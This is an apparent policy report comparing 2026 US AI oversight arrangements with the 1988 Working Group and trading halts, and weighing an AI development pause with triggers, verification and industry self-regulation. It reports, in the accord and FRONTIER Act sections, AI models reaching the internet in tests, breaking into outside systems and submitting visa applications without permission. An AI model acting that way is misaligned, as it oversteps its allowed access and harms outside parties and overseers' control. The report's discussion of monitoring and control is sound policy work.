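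The European Central Bank made a more specific request, giving the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

### Reviewing models before release

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before their public release (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*). The White House was also considering an "AI working group" to oversee such testing. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of 2023, welcomed the idea in a statement (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The institute wanted impartial experts to lead the group and the review process to have "real teeth".

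Trump chose a weaker arrangement. He had planned to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. He had reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and others 60 days to design a review process. It has four steps:

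1. Officials use classified tests to measure how well a model can hack.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

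Developers can decline to take part, and nothing in the order can be read as requiring a government licence. The order covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, or that might escape its developer's control, would not qualify on those grounds.

Days later, in the second week of June, the government used powers it held outside the voluntary process. It cited an unspecified national security concern and barred everyone except Americans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend both models for all its customers. The government later lifted these export controls.

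A developer deciding whether to submit a model for review now knew that officials could take it off the market. The exchanges of 1988 also negotiated with officials who had power over them. But the exchanges filed their rules with a known regulator under a published procedure, while Anthropic's customers lost access over a concern the government did not explain.

Officials finished the review framework by its 1 August deadline, and the White House briefed the companies on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the four developers had not seen the details beforehand. The attendees agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it.

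Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, compiled accounts of the framework's contents from press reports and people who know about the talks. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models, which users cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should reportedly submit models that are nearly ready for launch for review by officials from several parts of the administration.

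During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. That would briefly restrict the internal work that pacing is meant to slow, but the effect would probably be small because the developer may already have been using the model for months by the time it is ready for launch.

### Sharing vulnerabilities in July

The order of 2 June also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a "clearinghouse" for software vulnerabilities, working with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president. Under the order, the clearinghouse is meant to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the distribution of repairs. In July the White House announced a group of AI developers and providers of essential services. According to Carrier Management, its members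 share the vulnerabilities they find and try not to duplicate each other's work.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the group included developers of open-source models but did not name them. The order gives officials no power to force anyone to join or to punish a company for withholding information.

Rivals can cooperate on this task fairly easily. A developer that finds a flaw in a hospital's software loses no customers by reporting it, and every provider gains from early warnings. The group also began with fairly low legal risk, because the antitrust exemption for exchanging cyber threat information was in force until 30 September. Its nearest equivalent after the 1987 crash was the exchanges' own emergency contact network, the Conference on Intermarket Communication.

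### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. The company signatories were Anthropic's Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

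The text has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including its potential for hacking and for biological or chemical harm;
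- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

Companies should also ensure that their models do not get into other people's computer systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and accessed outside systems without permission.

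The board committee could be the most useful of these layers, because directors who heard directly from the safety team could act on a warning that executives had dismissed. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

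But the accord carries no penalties, and companies do not have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS pointed out. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The derivatives dealers of 2005 faced no penalties either, but they had deadlines and reported monthly. The accord's four layers include no such targets, which makes it closer to the hedge fund guidance of 2009, and outsiders will struggle to tell which companies have kept their word.

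Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact during a White House state dinner the week before, according to a source in Gold (2026), *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He pitched it at the dinner, held for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it, according to reports cited by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. In 1988, officials proposed the terms of the trading halts, and the exchanges turned them into rules. If the reports about Zuckerberg are right, one of the companies wrote the terms in 2026, and the president adopted them.

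Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. That does less damage than a refusal by the New York or Chicago exchanges would have done in 1988. A company can check its own models whatever its rivals do, whereas an exchange that halted trading alone lost business to the others.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models, although Amodei had called for pacing 17 days earlier. He described the accord as "a start" and said how to deal with the technology's risks was "still under discussion". Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

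Another part of the accord may lead the signatories to pacing. It encourages them to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, called this an overlooked concession. He expected Jay Clayton, whom Trump later put in charge of AI, to give the six companies an implicit go-ahead to form a self-regulatory organisation. Earlier in September, Trump had suggested that the Justice Department watch the industry.

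Implicit government approval would not be a defense to an antitrust claim, as the oil companies learned in 1940. Four of the six signatories were already defendants in the subscribers' lawsuit, filed 11 days earlier. Discussing how to audit a model would probably carry little legal risk for the signatories, but the accord would not protect them if they went on to discuss release dates.

The text also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". In 1988 the prospect of legislation helped push the exchanges towards an agreement. Trump opposed new AI rules, so the AI companies had less reason to fear that he would impose the steps if they neglected them.

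### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) listed three other officials:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman;
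- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the Treasury and defence secretaries, and Sacks as members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and no AI company has a seat on it.

Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, which made him a member of the Working Group. During those years the group held its December 2018 telephone call and prepared its report on money market funds. The Treasury secretary is another link between the two bodies, since he chairs the Working Group and sits on the Force.

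The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It must report within 120 days of that meeting, by around 12 February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

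They also divided up some practical work, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the White House accord. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early of hacks, breaches and "jailbreaks", in which users get around a model's safeguards. The White House said nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

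The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak remedies or "a failure to take responsibility". They had no licensing law to rely on, so any punishment would have to come from a member's own agency or from elsewhere in the government.

Ferguson has the clearest legal power among the leaders, because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving customers. If a signatory advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could treat this as deception. The accord may therefore be a little more enforceable than Trump's phrase "morally binding" suggests. But a company that neglected the four layers and made no claims about them would be much harder to sue.

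The Working Group produced its first report in 60 days, half the time Trump allowed the Force. The Working Group's task was easier to start because several other bodies had already studied the crash. The Force ordered its main study of the risks after its allotted time had begun, which leaves little time to turn the findings into an agreement with developers.

### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Officials in charge | Their powers over the firms | What the firms do | Deadline | Publicity |
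|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group, 1988 | Executive order | Treasury, Federal Reserve, SEC, CFTC | SEC and CFTC supervised the exchanges and approved their rules | Give their views when asked | First report in 60 days | Order and reports published, but no minutes |
| Bank briefing, April 2026 | None announced | Treasury, Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve supervises large banks | Hear a warning | None | No official account |
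| Review before release, June–August | Executive order | NSA, Treasury, Homeland Security and others | None under the order | Submit models if they choose | Framework in 60 days | Order published, but not the framework |
| Vulnerability group, July | The same order | Treasury, with security agencies | None under the order | Share and help repair flaws | Formation in 30 days | Announced without a list of developers |
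| White House accord, September | Signed pledge | The president; later Clayton and Cairncross | None under the accord | Set up controls and audits | None for the four layers | Text published; audit results can stay private |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Presidential announcement and charter | Clayton, Ferguson, Michael, Kupor and others | FTC can sue over deception or collusion | Give their views and report incidents | Report in 120 days | Membership and tasks announced |

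The largest difference is that officials have less everyday power over AI developers than the Working Group's members have over financial firms. Unlike an exchange that wants to change its rules, an AI developer needs no federal approval to train a model, and no official can require two developers to adopt matching rules. Export controls are powerful, as Anthropic found in June, but cutting off a model's users is a poor way to check whether a company is keeping a promise about its research.

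The Force is also much closer to the president. The Working Group's members could disagree openly about margins in 1988, but the Force answers to the White House, which can settle disputes between members. That could make the Force faster, but it also makes its promises depend on one president's views. Within a few weeks, Trump went from threatening the industry with the Justice Department to praising it for policing itself.

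The companies also have a larger role. Under the 1988 order, officials looked for private solutions but decided for themselves what to recommend. The September accord leaves the companies to both write and apply the standards. The Force did not exist when they signed it.

### Complaints about closed meetings

The strongest complaints concern the August framework. A person familiar with the officials' briefing on it told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended. Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That could help their developers by sparing them a review, or hurt them by denying them approval. Even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

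The exclusion also makes the framework less able to meet its own goals, because some of the models that worry Washington most are open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are close behind the leading American companies.

Semafor noted that a company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join the scheme without knowing its terms. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, warned that developers that join would see test results only "as appropriate" and would have little means of challenging the NSA's decision about a model. The order sets no time limit for officials to respond, which makes it harder to plan a release.

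The framework drew objections from people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, called it a rulebook for protecting the public and said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears burdensome regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" forming behind closed doors. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has her own bill, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public, where people could question it.

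On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly from then on (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The government has given few reasons for its secrecy. Before the August briefing, the White House declined to say whether it would publish the framework. The June order partly explains the secrecy, since it provides for classified tests and promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property. Developers could more easily train a model to pass a published test, and details of a model's hacking ability could help attackers. Neither concern explains why the public cannot know which kinds of model qualify, who reviews them or how a company can appeal.

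Later arrangements were somewhat more open. Trump posted the full accord on social media and said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. That list is broader than the 1988 order's, which mentioned only market bodies and major participants. Nguyen wanted to go further and give outside groups a formal role in advising on safety standards and the right to object publicly when companies ignored their advice.

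Secrecy can also harm the companies that officials invite, as Shah argued in his Notice & Comment article about the April meeting. Suppose hackers later break into one of the five banks. Three kinds of legal claim could turn on what its chief executive heard at the Treasury:

- shareholders could accuse the directors of ignoring a serious warning, which can make directors of Delaware companies personally liable;
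- investors could say the bank failed to disclose a material cybersecurity risk, as SEC rules require;
- the FTC or a private plaintiff could argue that the bank's security was unreasonable given what it knew.

Without a record, neither side could easily prove what the officials had said. No court has yet decided whether such a warning gives the board a duty to act, so liability under these possible claims is unsettled.

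Shah proposed that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, two other bank regulators and the federal cybersecurity agency issue joint guidance with four rules:

1. Officials would state in advance what justifies a meeting. One condition would be credible evidence that a model finds or exploits software flaws much better than earlier tools could.
2. They would specify which institutions must attend, including the most important banks and exposed energy and healthcare organisations, and require each to send its most senior executive.
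3. They would send everyone who attended a written summary by a set date.
4. Each institution would pass the summary to its board's risk committee, record its response and include the warning in its regular risk assessments.

He compared this with a 2021 rule on reporting computer incidents, which bank regulators wrote after years of informal coordination. He also warned against waiting for an emergency. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued hurried instructions to pipeline companies and spent two years revising them.

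Officials may prefer to leave no record because courts can demand documents, and because a written warning can look like a precedent that limits what they do next time. Shah answered that the banks' lawyers were already writing their own versions of the April warning, and that the officials could neither see nor correct those versions. His answer is persuasive for a meeting meant to get companies to act.

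The proposal would not satisfy those who want the August framework published, because Shah would let the summaries stay confidential under the legal privilege that covers bank supervision. AI developers have no bank-style supervisor, so officials who met them would need another legal basis for keeping a summary private. But a written record would be even more useful to developers than to banks, because competitors who meet to discuss safety may later have to convince a court that they did not discuss prices or release dates.

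## Which parts of the arrangement would work for AI developers, and which would not?

A committee like the Working Group could help AI developers exchange warnings, prepare for emergencies and agree in advance on the conditions for stopping, but it would struggle to make them stop. The trading halts of 1988 relied on a price that everybody could see, regulators with power over the exchanges, and a fixed time limit on each halt, and AI developers have no equivalent of any of these.

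### What would carry over

A president can create such a committee quickly. Reagan signed his order ten weeks after the Brady report. In 2026, the White House announced its group on software vulnerabilities about six weeks after Trump ordered it, Insurance Journal reported. A law would usually take longer, which matters when AI changes within months.

The 1988 committee could also start work quickly, because its members had staff who already supervised the markets. Officials know less about AI, and the think tank IFP concluded in August 2026 that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with technical progress. IFP wants Congress to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year and the power to place staff inside the leading developers. A committee without AI experts on staff would depend on the companies to explain their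 technology.

Training those experts takes time, which is a reason to begin before an emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and Covid-19. Its cases suggest that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems.

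A committee could also combine what separate agencies know. IFP proposes that CAISI test models and pass its findings to the agencies that deal with particular dangers, such as the NSA for hacking, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biological threats and the Treasury for financial ones. Some emergencies would involve several agencies at once. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety procedures. Developers' safety policies treat each kind of hazard separately and have no explicit plan for such a case.

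But agencies can pool only the information they have. Together, the Working Group's members could see most of what happened in the markets. The AI agencies could share everything they knew and still have little idea what a developer was training, because most of that information never leaves the company. IFP also prefers a clear leader to a committee of equals, and wants future executive orders to put the Commerce Department in charge of frontier AI.

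Agreeing on common triggers is the committee's most promising task. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that calls for stronger precautions when a model reaches a certain level of ability. But Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes the same level without them. If all of them had to act at the same level, none could cite a rival's missing safeguards as a reason to lower its own.

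An agreed trigger could help even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players can avert a disaster if they contribute enough between them. When players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to succeed. With a common trigger, each developer would at least know when the others were supposed to act. The exchanges' 250-point trigger worked this way too, even though nothing special happened to the market at exactly that level.

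Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would file their plans in advance. Each would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A committee with no legal powers could collect these plans, compare them and point out gaps. But it could not impose the penalties Mengesha suggests, such as making a company forfeit a deposit if it failed to act when its plan said it would.

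Regular contact would be even easier to copy. Mengesha warns that without it, people may have their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis. The exchanges solved this problem after 1987 with a directory and a conference line. AI developers and officials could set up the same things in a few weeks.

Officials would still rely on companies to volunteer information over that line. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had escaped a test and broken into other companies' systems. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

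### Power and a shared loss

The SEC could reject stock exchanges' rules, but no agency has that kind of power over AI development. Officials still have some leverage, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government later lifted both sets of restrictions through informal negotiations, as Lawfare noted. A committee whose members could block a product could use that power to bargain with developers.

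But this power mainly affects sales, while IFP's report is mostly about the risks of research inside the companies. Both companies also called the restrictions excessive for the safety problems officials had found. Without an agreed standard, the two sides would probably have the same argument every time officials intervened.

The exchanges also had reason to cooperate because they had all just suffered in the same crash, but AI developers expect large gains from staying ahead. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. A company that did this first might expect a lead that no rival could close.

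A disaster could change the developers' minds. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on international AI rules may be possible only after a crisis, as the Chernobyl accident led to agreement on nuclear safety and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to new rules for banks. They also warn that crises do not reliably produce good rules, and their evidence comes from a few famous cases. Any shared loss would have to be large to have this effect. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company outside the group of leading developers, and the leading developers responded with public statements and a promise to admit evaluators but did not agree on a common trigger.

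Fear of harsh laws might unite developers sooner, as it helped unite the exchanges in 1988. IFP warns that a frightened public could demand crude measures that would hurt every developer, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

### An AI version of the circuit breaker

A hypothetical rule for the leading American developers shows how much harder their problem is. If one developer's model improved as much in a month as the best models had in the previous six, measured on a secret set of AI research tasks, all the developers would have to stop using AI to design or train new models. They could keep selling their existing ones.

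| Step | Trading halt of 1988 | AI pause in the example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Dow falls 250 points | Six months' progress in one month | A public measure that nobody disputes |
| Duration | One hour | 30 days, with one extension of 30 days | A reason to think the time is enough |
| Who declares it | Each exchange, under its own rules | CAISI's director | Legal power to order a pause |
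| Who verifies it | Anyone watching the market | Outside evaluators and meters in data centres | Proven methods and access to every site |
| What lifts it | The clock | The clock, or evaluators' approval | An agreed test of safety |

The rule is close to what IFP means by pacing. IFP would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. Developers that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or serving customers. They would keep earning money during a pause, so it would cost them less than a complete stop.

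The trigger would be harder to agree on for AI, because researchers disagree about how quickly AI is improving, whereas nobody could dispute that the Dow had fallen 250 points. IFP reported that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. Tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Under the example rule, one organisation might call for a pause when the other saw no reason for one.

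The rate of progress also changes quickly. One common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. IFP reported in August that time horizons in software engineering were doubling about every seven months. In November the evaluation group METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Between quarterly reviews, time horizons would grow by about 35 per cent at the slower rate and 78 per cent at the faster one. A trigger set at a fixed level could therefore become outdated within months, whereas the exchanges' triggers took years to do so.

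The example avoids this by using a rate of progress. However, at METR's rate, time horizons roughly triple in six months, so one developer's model would have to triple its time horizon in a single month to set off the pause. If progress stayed at METR's rate, models could become extremely capable without ever triggering the pause. The developers would probably also need a fixed level, and would have to keep revising it.

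Companies could also affect when the trigger was reached, because a developer can put off testing an unfinished model, while an exchange can't choose when share prices fall. To prevent this, evaluators would have to test every large internal model on a fixed schedule. Even then they could miss something. Mengesha cites research showing that sophisticated tests fail to capture how risks develop in the real world.

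A false alarm that paused AI development would interrupt research for a month, whereas the unnecessary trading halts of October 1997 closed the market for part of an afternoon. Mengesha warns that false alarms also reduce confidence in a system and create pressure to relax its standards.

**Duration.** A one-hour trading halt was long enough for traders to reassess the situation, but nobody knows how long it takes to make a dangerous model safe. A thirty-day pause might be enough to repair a faulty monitoring system but not to solve a basic problem in controlling AI.

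The example allows a pause of at most 60 days, after which work would resume even if the evaluators were still worried. Officials who wanted more time would need a new agreement or a law. A pause with no fixed end would avoid this problem, but developers would be much less likely to agree to it.

The exchanges had written the trading halts into their own rules, so nobody had to decide during a panic whether to stop. CAISI's director could announce that a model had reached the trigger, but CAISI has no legal power to make a developer stop. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give AI safety institutes formal authority to respond to crises, with democratic oversight and triggers set in advance. The rule should leave the director as little discretion as possible, because developers and politicians would press for a favourable decision.

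**Who verifies it.** A trade during a halt would have left a record, but a developer could break an AI pause inside its own data centre. IFP describes four ways to check:

- meters that record a data centre's power use, which can suggest whether its chips are training a model or answering customers;
- secure mechanisms in the chips that help confirm what they have been doing;
- spot checks that run a small sample of the work again and compare the results;
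- a trusted AI system that inspects confidential records, reports whether the company kept the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of these is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. The example rule would also be hard to check with meters alone. Power use might show that a company was training a model, but not whether people or an AI had designed the experiment. Evaluators inside the company would also need to see its research records.

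IFP thinks the threat of legal action may already make enforcement possible within the United States without new technology. That would require a law or an enforceable contract. A committee like the Working Group could provide neither, but it could help develop the technology. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists for this, and thinks official leadership may be necessary to get developers to work together closely. In one planned competition, teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their computers, then compete for prizes for cheating undetected or catching cheats. Rivals could take part without slowing their own research, so the work would suit a committee that had to rely on persuasion.

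After a trading halt, every exchange reopened at about the same time, and nobody had to prove that the market was safe. An AI pause could end the same way, but the danger might remain. Its end could instead depend on a test. In the example, evaluators could lift the pause early if they repeatedly tried and failed to get the model past its developer's controls. The leading developer would want an easy test so that it could resume quickly, while a rival might prefer a hard one. They would need to agree on the test before they knew which of them it would affect.

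### Foreign and open-weight developers

An American committee could not require Chinese developers to attend. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing set of dozens of Chinese rivals. Three companies can agree more easily than dozens can, but an agreement among the three would hold only until other developers threatened to overtake them.

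Estimates of their lead differ. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. CAISI's comparison covers only released models, so it doesn't measure the gap between companies' internal ones.

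A three-month American pause would use up three-quarters of a four-month lead, or three-eighths of an eight-month lead. This assumes Chinese developers would continue at the same speed, but those that rely on distillation might also slow down if American companies stopped releasing better models to learn from. The 60-day maximum in the example would fit within even the lowest estimate of the lead, unlike the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

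Open-weight models are a further difficulty because nobody can recall them. An exchange controls where trading happens, whereas people who have downloaded a model can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. A pause could delay stronger models but would not affect those already released. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of 2026. It therefore regards restrictions on American models as temporary protection, and wants the United States to use the time to improve its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

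China already has some rules for AI developers. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that since 2023 many providers of public AI services have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. A framework that a Shanghai laboratory helped to write in 2025 goes further by setting "yellow lines" that call for more precautions and "red lines" that can lead to limits on a model's development or release. But the framework is also voluntary, and the government's rules deal mainly with content and security, not catastrophes.

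Both governments could in principle commit their own developers to the same trigger, as the SEC and the CFTC did with their exchanges in 1988, but each would have to trust the other's checks. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept an agreement that gives outsiders access to its models' confidential weights and training processes. Some new verification methods would avoid such access but are not ready. IFP expects that, until they are, a reliable international agreement would need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres.

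The two presidents also disagree about regulation. When they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The US and Chinese governments have made more progress on communication. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September. He kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Six days later, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent announced that Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI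 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither agreement would make a developer pause.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on the first day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft appear on both lists.

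The developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". The promise therefore covers the internal work that a pause would have to include. But the text does not specify when a company must use these mechanisms, so each company can still decide for itself.

The signatories also agreed to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, outsiders could compare models more easily, which would help anyone designing a common trigger. The signatories made general commitments to share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems, but they did not agree on a joint mechanism for this. They only recognised the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

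According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. SpaceXAI is missing from both lists of signatories. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed out of the four developers, including Amodei's own, whose leaders backed his call for pacing in September. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

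The missing companies matter less for some promises than for others. OpenAI can build a shutdown mechanism whether or not Google does, but it would be much less willing to use it for a month while Google kept working.

### Capture and dissent

A committee that met the same few companies regularly might adopt those companies' view of the problem. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord that his company then signed. Large developers could also propose triggers that suited them, such as a test that their models would pass easily but a smaller rival's would not. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not any single company or interest group.

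Mengesha suggests that an independent technical panel with rotating membership choose the emergency scenarios and set the standards for audits. This would make it harder for one company to influence the results for long. But many people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, or may want to. Paying the panel from public funds and temporarily barring its members from industry jobs would reduce this problem but make recruitment harder. IFP also wants CAISI to consult chipmakers, foreign developers and independent evaluators when it writes guidelines, so that the largest American companies are not its only advisers.

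The committee could publish the definition of each trigger and the reasons for choosing it while keeping the test questions secret. Smaller companies would then know which rules applied to them, and outsiders could object before an emergency.

A committee could also silence one of its own members, as the Working Group's majority tried to do in 1998 when Brooksley Born wanted to ask questions about derivatives. Born led an independent agency, so she could publish her questions despite her colleagues' objections. An AI agency might be easier to silence. CAISI, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department. If it warned that a new model was close to the trigger but the White House wanted the developer to release the model, the commerce secretary could order CAISI to drop the matter.

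IFP's proposal to give CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official would help it to be heard, but would not protect it if that official disagreed. The order creating an AI committee could add three safeguards:

- the committee could not restrict a member agency's existing powers, including its power to ask the public for evidence;
- any member, and CAISI's director, could publish a dissent alongside the committee's reports, leaving out classified details;
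- if one of them gave a formal warning, the others would have to answer in writing within two weeks and send copies to Congress.

A president could revoke these rules as easily as he made them. They also would not prevent a majority from persuading Congress to take its side, as Born's colleagues did in 1998.

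## Would a supervised industry body or a statutory council work better?

An industry body under government supervision would probably suit AI developers better than a council of officials set up by law. The Working Group could not bind any firm, whereas a supervised industry body can write rules that its members must obey. Officials let the Working Group lapse in the early 1990s, and a statutory council would prevent that. But AI developers have few regulators for such a council to coordinate.

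### Where FINRA gets its powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms. It was formed in 2007, when the NASD, the dealers' association that had resisted the trading halts of 1988, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

FINRA's authority rests on compulsory membership. As Thomas (2026) explained in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, a brokerage firm must join before it can trade securities, so expulsion can end its business. FINRA writes rules on matters from record-keeping to fraud, within limits set by the SEC. Minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones need SEC approval after public comment, a process that often takes a few months.

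FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

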